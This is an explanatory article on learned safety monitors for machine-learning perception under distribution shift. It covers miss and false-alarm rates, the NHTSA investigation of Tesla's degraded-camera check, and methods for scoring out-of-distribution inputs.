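# Silent failure of learned safety checks under distribution shift, and statistical assurance of their failure rates

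## Learned safety checks, unfamiliar inputs and silent failure

A learned safety check is a software component, trained on data, that is used during operation to assess whether a machine can safely continue what it is doing. Cars, robots and drones need such checks because they rely on neural networks to interpret camera images, and neural networks make mistakes that engineers cannot list in advance. A silent failure occurs when the network misreads the scene, the check raises no alarm and the machine carries on. The risk is greatest under distribution shift, when the data a machine meets in operation differ from the data on which engineers trained or adjusted its components. Estimating how often silent failures happen, and deciding what evidence could support an estimate, involves machine learning, statistics and safety engineering.

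### One camera frame, from sensor to fallback

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h. A neural network turns each frame from the front camera into a list of objects, each with a position, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence between 0 and 1. The planning software brakes or drives on according to that list. The network is the main function, meaning the perception or control component whose errors the safety check should catch. The check runs alongside the network and computes a score from the image, the network's internal values or its output, with higher scores for more suspicious frames. A score above a set threshold raises an alarm, which triggers a fallback such as braking. Engineers set the threshold beforehand, usually with a calibration set, which is held-out data with known outcomes.

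A failure monitor raises an alarm but does not choose an action. A safety filter replaces a proposed action with a safer one, such as a lower speed. Engineers can write either kind by hand as a set of rules, but this is difficult for camera images. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of an emergency brake. A laser measures the distance to an obstacle but cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a simple rule cannot extract anything useful from raw pixel values. Engineers therefore fit the check to data, as they do the main function. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the main function and predicts the risk attached to its output. Because the two share inputs, one bad image can cause errors in both.

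Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, classify the fallbacks that can follow an alarm by how much of the machine's function they preserve: a controlled stop, a switch to a simpler backup controller, or reduced operation at lower speed with a longer following distance. None of these is safe everywhere. Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing control to a driver is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction. An emergency stop on a motorway is also hazardous. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres each second, so a correct alarm may be useless if it comes two seconds late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that engineers specify a required response and a deadline for each monitored condition, as well as the signal and threshold. *Physical AI* (2026) treats monitoring, command filtering and recovery as separate steps because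 detection alone does not prevent harm.

### Why no error message appears

When a wheel-speed sensor's cable breaks, the voltage leaves its permitted range or the messages stop, and ordinary diagnostics detect the fault within milliseconds and report an error code. By contrast, a neural network that receives an image unlike anything in its training data does the same arithmetic as always and returns a result in the usual format. Yang and Wang define silent failure as a confident wrong output with no crash, exception or error code. The difference is one of degree, since conventional systems can also fail latently or send plausible wrong values, but engineers have established methods for analysing those faults.

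The arithmetic explains the confidence. Many classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns the raw scores z for each label into shares:

share of label k = exp(z_k) / sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j

The softmax shares are positive and add up to 1 for any image. Suppose a network has the labels car, pedestrian and cyclist, and a horse walks onto the road. If the raw scores are 6, 1 and 1, the network outputs "car" with 98.7% confidence, and it has no label for "none of these". Ferreira and colleagues give a similar example, in which a dog crosses in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street images with no category for dogs. They regard softmax as a normalisation step that was never designed to yield meaningful probabilities. An object detector can return an empty list, but it can do so both when it misses an unfamiliar object and when the road is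 clear. A learned safety check is also a function of this type. It returns a score for a snowstorm even if its training data contained none, and a low score there looks the same as a low score on a sunny street.

Yang and Wang tested a pedestrian detector in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 100 ordinary drives and 100 with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians. Their safety rule required the detector to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames for any pedestrian within 30 metres. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the 100 difficult drives and gave no internal sign of trouble. In one of them, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The US investigation of Tesla's check for degraded cameras also concerns this kind of loss of vision. A monitor generated from the written rule caught 29 of the 31 failures. In the other two, the detector gave the pedestrian a different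 label, such as "statue", with high confidence, so a rule about low confidence was not triggered. The result somewhat overstates how well the monitor works, because the failures it had to find were breaches of the rule it was built from.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

The concept of dataset shift gives "unfamiliar" a more exact meaning. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint probability P(x, y) between an old and a new situation, where x is the input, such as a camera frame, and y is the correct answer, such as the right steering angle. The joint probability equals both P(x) × P(y | x) and P(y) × P(x | y), and the common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

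In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in the dark, but the model can get it wrong because it has learned to match images to labels only for the kinds of images it was trained on. Fog heavier than the designers expected or a camera mount that has worked loose has the same effect.

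Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, P(y), while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) notes that steering angles in a driving dataset from the online school Udacity are predominantly near zero. Most driving is straight, so sharp bends are rare in the data, but they would be common on a mountain road. If engineers know the new frequencies, they can correct for the shift by using Bayes' theorem to reweight each answer's old probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one.

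Concept shift changes the relation P(y | x), so that the same input now calls for a different answer. For a car built for US roads and shipped to Britain, an empty lane to the right of the centre line was once the correct lane and is now the lane for oncoming traffic. Hodge and colleagues list this example under covariate shift, since the vehicles, weather and road layout also look different, and real changes do tend to combine more than one kind of shift. Concept shift is the hardest kind to handle because, as *Shift Happens* observes, the relation has changed in an unknown way. The image need not look unusual, so a check that only scores how unusual the frame is could miss the change.

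The size of a distribution shift is a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) measured shift between weeks of road testing by training a classifier to tell which week a driving scenario came from. The classifier was right 53.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the weeks differed detectably but only slightly. The paper also cautions that even a detectable shift may not affect every performance measure equally. An assessment therefore has to count how often the main function and the check go wrong.

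### Misses, false alarms and accuracy

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) describes, for software checks in general, four ways a main function with a check can behave on each input: correct output without an alarm, correct output with a false alarm, detected failure and undetected failure. The following counts for 10,000 frames are invented, and "unsafe" means that the main function is wrong.

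| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Main function right | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |

The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases in which the check gives no alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it gives an alarm, here 20 of 9,900, or 0.2%. Accuracy, the share of all frames that the check judged correctly, is (20 + 9,880) / 10,000, or 99%, even though the check misses four out of five unsafe cases. A check that never raises an alarm would also score 99% on these frames. Accuracy depends mostly on how the check handles the more common kind of case, which for any roadworthy vehicle is the safe kind.

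### The rate of silent failure

What matters on the road combines the two components:

rate of silent failure = rate of main-function failures × probability that the check misses, given such a failure

In the table this is 1% × 80%, or 0.8% of frames. If a main function makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours and the check misses a fifth of those errors, a silent failure occurs about once in 5,000 hours. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) uses the same relation to calculate the miss rate. It measures the share of cases in which the main function is wrong and the check is silent, which it calls residual hazard, and divides this by the share of cases in which the main function is wrong. For a check that judges the situation rather than another component, the first factor is the rate of unsafe situations.

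The second factor is a conditional probability that applies to failures of this particular main function under these particular conditions of use. A figure from a test set is therefore valid only for the mixture of failures in that set. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) show how much such a figure can change in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a small network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft and added a check on the network's internal values. The check stores the ranges of these values for correct detections and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside them. The researchers tested the network and the check on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not seen, and then on altered copies of those images. The miss rates below are ratios calculated from their figures.

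| Test images | Network wrong | Network wrong, no alarm | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 16.2% | 80% |
| Strong brightness change | 60.5% | 40.1% | 66% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 76.9% | 94% |

Under strong noise both factors rose, and silent failures became almost five times as common. In the brightness row, the check caught a larger share of errors than on the unaltered images, but silent failures still more than doubled because the network made three times as many errors. The error rates are high partly because Dario and colleagues required a close fit between the predicted and true outlines of the runway, and the noise is artificial, so these are not estimates for a real aircraft. But an engineer who had measured the 16.2% in the first row and written it into a safety document would have been wrong about the other two rows, and could not have discovered this from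 the first row alone.

If unsafe cases become more or less frequent but otherwise look the same as before, the miss rate measured in testing still holds. The rate of silent failure then changes in proportion to the frequency of unsafe cases, the first factor in the formula. This is label shift, with "safe" and "unsafe" as the labels, and it is the mild case. If the inputs themselves change, the new unsafe cases may have a different miss rate, and the one measured in testing is no guarantee of it.

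A new version of the main function can have the same effect even if the road stays the same. A check that examines outputs gets its cases from the main function, so two main functions on the same road give the same check different cases, as Popov and Strigini show. Suppose a controller fails ten times in 1,000 hours and the check misses one of those failures. Retraining removes seven failures that the check used to catch and introduces one that it misses. The controller now fails only four times in 1,000 hours, but silent failures have doubled from one to two. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) found in simulated driving that further training could make the controller's own behaviour safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe.

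A check's measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brake relied on a pedestrian detector, and injected image faults such as smoke and sun flare over 53 runs. The check missed about a quarter of the detection errors and half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time to stops.

### What a ranking score leaves out

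Research on detection methods mostly reports a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), instead of either rate. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it requires no choice of threshold, but for the same reason it doesn't measure performance at the threshold that a machine actually uses.

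Suppose a check scores all good frames between 0.3 and 0.4 and all bad frames between 0.5 and 0.6, with the alarm threshold at 0.45. It makes no mistakes, and its AUROC is 1. If every score drops by 0.2 at night, AUROC remains 1 because each bad frame still outranks each good one, but the check misses every bad frame because their scores are now below the threshold. If the scores had risen by 0.2 instead, the check would have raised an alarm on every frame. Methods such as conformal prediction, which derives the threshold from ranked calibration scores, bound an error rate only if new cases resemble the calibration cases in a precise sense. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot model that turns images and instructions into movements, tests only how well its scores rank completed runs. For deployment, it recommends setting thresholds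 on separate clean data and reporting measurements of misses, false alarms and usable lead time.

Another common benchmark figure does fix a threshold. It is the share of bad inputs caught when the check accepts 95% of good ones, which means a false-alarm rate of 5%. At ten camera frames a second, this gives 1,800 false alarms an hour. Neighbouring frames tend to set off the alarm together, so there would be fewer separate events, but still far too many for a car that brakes at each one. Even the 0.2% rate in the invented table gives 72 false alarms an hour. Engineers would have to raise the threshold to make the car usable, and the benchmark did not measure the miss rate at that higher threshold.

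## A case on the road: Tesla's check for degraded camera vision

In a laboratory test, researchers know how many unsafe cases they gave a check and can count the ones it missed. On public roads, a miss often comes to light only when a car crashes. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating crashes of Tesla cars whose drivers were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's software for partly automated driving under a driver's supervision. NHTSA suspects that the component meant to detect when the cameras cannot see properly failed to do so, or warned the driver too late.

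### Why the cars have such a check

FSD relies entirely on cameras to see the road ahead. Until mid-2021 Tesla also used radar, whose radio waves are unaffected by sun glare and pass through fog and dust much better than light does. When Tesla began to drop radar, it developed what NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) calls a degradation detection system, and installed it in new and existing cars through a software update. NHTSA does not give Tesla's reasons, but a car with no other view of the road ahead clearly needs to recognise when its images have become too poor to drive on. The driving software is the main function, the degradation detection system is the failure monitor, and the fallback is a driver who takes over after an alert.

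The main function and the check depend on the same cameras, so glare can make both fail. Radar would have supplied separate evidence. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, describes the document as relevant to design changes in the check and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA asks for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind the document.

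### The nine crashes

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on October 17, 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) cites reports of four crashes in which a Tesla drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD active. NHTSA received the reports under its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. It described the suspected problem broadly, as a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react to reduced visibility.

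On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then the case included nine crashes, and the number of vehicles covered had grown from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. The investigation had also narrowed from the car's general response to poor visibility to the check itself. The suspected defect was now that the degradation detection system failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

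Two of the nine crashes came from Tesla's submissions and seven from crash reports or the media. One person died and one was injured. The fatal crash happened on an Arizona highway on November 28, 2023. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) that a 71-year-old woman had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident when a Tesla Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed in sun glare. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the parties settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

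In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the check "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired camera visibility", gave no alert until immediately before the impact, or both. NHTSA has not published how many of the nine crashes involved each failure. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not make clear whether that was true of all nine crashes, and in the fatal one the car struck a pedestrian.

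The late alerts complicate any count of misses. In these cases the check raised an alarm, but too late for the driver to use it. NHTSA's description of the defect also covers these cases. A miss rate for this check would therefore need a deadline, after which an alarm counts as a miss.

### Tesla's updates

Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the check the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla told the regulator that, by its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It might not have prevented them, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts in time. NHTSA is concerned about both the original check and the updated version.

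The three out of nine figure also covers only crashes in which the old check had failed or warned too late, so it can indicate how many of the old check's failures the update might repair, but not the update's overall success rate. Suppose the update catches a third of the cases that the old check missed and still catches everything the old check caught. The miss rate then falls by a third, which could mean from 30% to 20% or from 3% to 2%. These nine crashes also cannot show whether the update misses cases that the old check caught.

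On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described a "direct photon-counting" capability for its cameras that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this works as described, it improves the main function and leaves fewer dangerous moments for the check to catch. It could also disturb the check by altering the camera data the check receives and so shifting the scores relative to the threshold. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether it adjusted the check's thresholds because of photon counting.

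### The driver as the fallback

According to The Independent's coverage of a separate FSD investigation, Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must always be ready to intervene. This matters for interpreting the nine crashes, because an attentive driver can often see glare or fog and brake without an alert. A missed alert therefore leads to a crash only if the driver also fails to react.

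NHTSA is concerned that the car may have given drivers little reason to react. It writes in the July letter that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. One of them, "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", would give a driver who believed it less reason to take over in a snowstorm.

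The design of the alert matters for the same reason. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its audible chime, and NHTSA asks why Tesla did this and how it tested the effect on drivers. Someone looking away from the screen could miss a silent yellow message, but a count of the check's detections would still include it as a success.

Tesla's reasons are not public. A company might tone down an alert because drivers see it too often when nothing is wrong, and false alarms that trigger braking cause problems of their own. On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation, opened in 2022, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, as Reuters reported in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In the letter, NHTSA asks what Tesla did in updates released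 since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether the changes made the system miss more real cases, as a higher alarm threshold would.

### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

Several of the letter's 24 requests are for data that could be used to calculate a failure rate. In the most direct one, NHTSA asks for the decision threshold and the counts of true alarms, false alarms, correct silences and incorrect silences for two components called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Those counts would give the miss rate on Tesla's test data. NHTSA also asks how large the training, validation and test sets are, and how many examples in each show fog, glare or airborne dust. If the test set contained little glare, a low miss rate would be little evidence of how the components perform when the car is driving into a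 low sun.

These questions are also the best public evidence that the check is at least partly learned, because a regulator would be unlikely to ask for the training data and classification threshold of handwritten rules. But NHTSA separately asks Tesla to describe the logic and algorithms that detect degraded visibility, and no public description shows which parts of the check are learned and which are handwritten.

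NHTSA also asks about timing. For each condition in which FSD hands control to the driver, it wants to know how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, and how long the system then takes to alert the driver. It also asks how long the system takes to decide whether to stay engaged, and how long after an alert it disengages. With these figures, NHTSA could distinguish a check that recognises glare too slowly from one that recognises it promptly but warns the driver late, two faults that need different repairs.

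NHTSA also asks which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Tesla can list only the conditions it has found, so a short list could mean either a capable check or limited testing. NHTSA also requests the greatest distances at which the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. These figures would help establish when the main function is impaired, which is needed to judge whether the check should have raised an alarm.

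To measure exposure, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage since July 2024 by vehicle model and driving mode, which separates miles on FSD from miles driven manually. For each design change related to the suspected defect, it also asks what reduction in the crash rate Tesla expected and what reduction, if any, followed.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", individual crashes and false alarms. The August deadline still applied to the requests for the mileage, the time intervals, the alert changes and the error counts. As of early December 2026, no public version of the answers was known, and neither was any recall or closure of the investigation.

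The answers may stay confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), which accompanied its first response, argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own vehicles. NHTSA recorded in August 2025 that a later response was entirely confidential. In a case brought by The Washington Post, a federal judge accepted that Tesla's crash narratives and software version data qualify as confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

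NHTSA has not decided that the check is defective. In its documents, it refers to an "alleged defect" and to data that "raise concerns". An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months and is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

### Nine crashes and no denominator

The nine crashes establish that the check can fail in ordinary glare and dust. They do not establish how often it fails, because nobody has published how often it faced such conditions. Leaving aside crashes that follow a timely alert, the relation is:

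crashes = dangerous episodes of poor vision × miss rate × share of misses that end in a crash

NHTSA's documents supply only the number on the left, and many combinations on the right fit it. The figures below are invented.

| Dangerous episodes | Miss rate | Misses that end in a crash | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 1 in 100 | 9 |

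A check that misses nine out of ten dangerous episodes and one that misses fewer than one in a hundred could both result in nine crashes. In the last row, drivers rescue the car less often than in the first, so a much better check results in the same number of crashes. The check failed in every crash NHTSA reviewed, but we can infer little from this about how often it misses dangerous episodes, because timely alerts tend to prevent crashes and so keep the check's successes out of the review.

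Dividing crashes by FSD miles would give a crash rate and show whether crashes are rising faster than use. But that rate would be a poor measure of how often the check fails, because clear-weather miles hardly test the check and NHTSA did not ask Tesla to break the miles down by visibility. The mileage request also starts in July 2024, seven months after the fatal crash, so including that crash in the rate would require mileage from an earlier period.

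The count of nine crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing the relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. The regulator is examining six more crashes that may be related. In December 2025 it requested data on 22 reported crashes, and in March 2026 on another eight, according to the titles of Tesla's confidentiality requests. It has not published how it selected the nine. NHTSA's file for the engineering analysis lists no complaints from owners. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety, because a driver who passes through glare without getting an alert or hitting anything may never learn that the check failed.

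The count also depends on how recently FSD must have been active. The July letter includes a crash if FSD was active within the 15 seconds before it. The Standing General Order uses 30 seconds, and Tesla's published safety statistics use five, according to a letter from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). If a driver sees danger, switches FSD off and crashes ten seconds later, the crash therefore appears in the regulator's count but not in Tesla's. The senators also object that NHTSA does not require manufacturers to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, and that Tesla may receive no data from a car whose communication equipment is destroyed in a crash.

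To estimate the miss rate, Tesla or NHTSA would need a sample of FSD drives chosen without regard to whether they ended in a crash. Reviewers would judge from the video when the cameras were too impaired for safe driving, and compare those moments with the check's alerts. Video from impaired cameras may not show what they failed to capture, so the reviewers would also need other evidence, such as radar data from a test car.

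## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Tesla has not made public how its check scores a camera image, but researchers have published dozens of methods for scoring how unfamiliar an input is. An input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Each method takes one input and returns one number, the OOD score.

The methods differ mainly in which part of the network they use. An image classifier converts the image into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features and written h. For each label k, its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight specific to that label and adds up the products to get the raw score z_k, which enters the softmax step. An OOD score can use the softmax shares, the raw scores, the features, or a separate model of what training data look like. In the formulas below, a higher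 value means a less familiar input; many papers use the opposite sign.

### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest method uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence the network already reports:

score = 1 − largest softmax share

The idea is that a network should hesitate between labels when an object fits none of them. But softmax shares depend only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 6, 1 and 1 give the top label 98.7%, and so do raw scores of 12, 7 and 7, although the network responded much more strongly to the second image. The energy score keeps that information:

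energy = −log(sum of exp(z_k) over all labels k)

The energy is −6.01 for the first image and −12.01 for the second. Training a classifier tends to lower the energy of the training images, so a high energy suggests that an image is unfamiliar.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced this score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* and tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. The largest softmax share was 1.0 for one CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax score accepted an average of 51% of the unfamiliar images across six collections, and the energy score accepted 33%. On pictures of textures, the energy score ranked images slightly worse than softmax did, with an AUROC of 0.852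 against 0.885.

Output scores fail to flag an unfamiliar input when it produces a strong, one-sided response, and common network designs do not prevent this. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. They proved that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings the confidence in some label as close to 100% as one likes. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each. Far enough out in a given direction, the input stays in one region, so the gaps between raw scores keep growing, and softmax converts them into near certainty. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to camera images, but it does show that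 confidence does not automatically fall as inputs become less familiar.

### Why the horse looks like a car

The earlier horse example shows what goes wrong inside the classifier. Suppose the network computes four features, with these invented values and weights.

| | Long body | Upright shape | Fur | Shine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of a car | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Features of the horse | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
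| Weights for "car" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights for "pedestrian" | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights for "cyclist" | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The horse's raw score for "car" is 3 × 2 = 6, and its scores for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" are both 0.5 × 2 = 1. The exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 2.7, so the share for "car" is 403.4 / 408.9, or 98.7%. The car gets the same raw scores, because the features that distinguish it from the horse have zero weight. Softmax, energy and every other score computed from the output are therefore the same for both images.

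The weights for fur are zero because fur does not help to tell cars, pedestrians and cyclists apart. Training optimizes the network only to separate the labels in its training data, so the earlier layers may not compute a fur feature at all. If they compute neither fur nor shine, the car and the horse also have identical features, and a method that uses features cannot separate them either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a classifier for cars and trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes a dog from both.

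### Distances between features

If the fur feature survives, a distance between features reveals the horse. The Mahalanobis distance compares the features h of a new input with the average features μ_c of each label c:

score = smallest value, over all labels c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training features spread in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. In one dimension, a deviation of 2 contributes 16 to the score if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 if it is 4. Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about the shape of the data. They store the training features and score an input by the distance from h to the k-th closest stored example.

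Both methods depend heavily on the network that supplies the features. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) compared 16 existing scores on five combinations of network and training data. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.815 on a small convolutional network, but 0.448, worse than guessing, on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. In the transformer test, the method could store only about 1% of the training images. With all of them, its AUROC was 0.778. Yang and colleagues attribute the low AUROC to hubness. In spaces with many dimensions, a few stored examples become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of inputs, which makes unfamiliar inputs appear close to the training data. The Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs from 0.636 to 0.879 across the five combinations.

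### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. If they disagree about an input, the training data presumably did not settle the answer. The usual measure of disagreement uses entropy, H(p) = −sum of p_k log p_k, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest for an even split:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

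Suppose two networks both give "car" and "pedestrian" 50% each. The disagreement is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, because their predictions are the same. If one network gives "car" 100% and the other gives "pedestrian" 100%, the disagreement is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69. The formula can separate an ambiguous image from one on which the networks disagree. Robot world models, which predict what happens after an action, use disagreement in a similar way.

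Ensembles fail on the horse if every member has learned to ignore fur, because they then all agree on "car". Li and colleagues raise the more general objection that additional training data constrain the network's parameters more tightly, so disagreement shrinks even on unfamiliar inputs. They tested this by approximating the full range of plausible weights for a last layer trained to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of a single network. The test covers only the last layer, where the weights do converge. Complete networks that agree on all the training data can still differ on other inputs, so ensembles may keep some of their value in practice.

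### Density and reconstruction models

A density model estimates how common an input is in the training data and scores it by how rare it is:

score = −log p(h)

The model can work on features, as here, or directly on pixels. A Gaussian mixture represents p as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters. A normalizing flow learns a reversible transformation g that maps the training features to a standard bell curve N. The density at h is then N(g(h)) times the factor by which g stretches or compresses volume around h.

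An input's rarity differs from the probability that it comes from another distribution. By Bayes' theorem, that probability depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns high unfamiliarity scores to values far from 0 on either side, including familiar values near −2, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data badly, but it ranks larger values as less familiar and reaches the best possible AUROC of about 0.92. In their experiments on image features, a Gaussian model also detected unfamiliar images better as they made it fit familiar features worse.

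Reconstruction methods train a network to compress an input and rebuild it. The score is the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version, on the assumption that the network rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly. This assumption fails for unfamiliar inputs that are easy to rebuild. An image of uniform grey fog contains little detail, so the network may rebuild it almost perfectly even if the training data contained no fog.

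### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that feature distances and output scores are inherently flawed proxies for how unfamiliar an input is. A feature distance measures how unusual the network's features are, and an output score measures how uncertain the network is among the known labels. Either can be low for an input from a completely different distribution.

Their simplest demonstration uses a small network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When the researchers gave it images of dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had needed features such as ears and fur to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, but dogs share those features, and nothing in the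 task required it to tell cats from dogs.

Li and colleagues measured how much of the error comes from missing features by building an oracle, a linear classifier trained on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. The features came from four frozen networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A real detector could not be trained this way, because its designers do not have the unfamiliar images. On difficult collections, even the oracle could not fully separate the two kinds of image. Li and colleagues call the shortfall, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, the irreducible error. The name is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot. But separating them is much harder for a detector built without the unfamiliar images than for the oracle.

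The Mahalanobis distance can also perform poorly when the features contain the necessary information. It adds up deviations across all directions, so irrelevant directions can hide the few that reveal the difference. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the 32 to 256 most useful directions, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. Engineers can't make the same selection in advance, because the best directions depend on which unfamiliar inputs appear. The 32 directions chosen to detect one collection of unfamiliar images made detection of other collections worse.

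Output scores are also poor at distinguishing ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network may reasonably be unsure which label to give, even though the photographs are familiar. Output scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of the known categories, as they were about familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and several collections, output-score thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

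### Larger models, outliers and an extra label

Larger networks trained on more data learn more features, some of which happen to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that this helps, but slowly. The largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale image data, still had an irreducible error above 5% on unfamiliar images chosen to resemble ImageNet. The best of six practical scores also remained well short of the oracle, largely because of irrelevant features.

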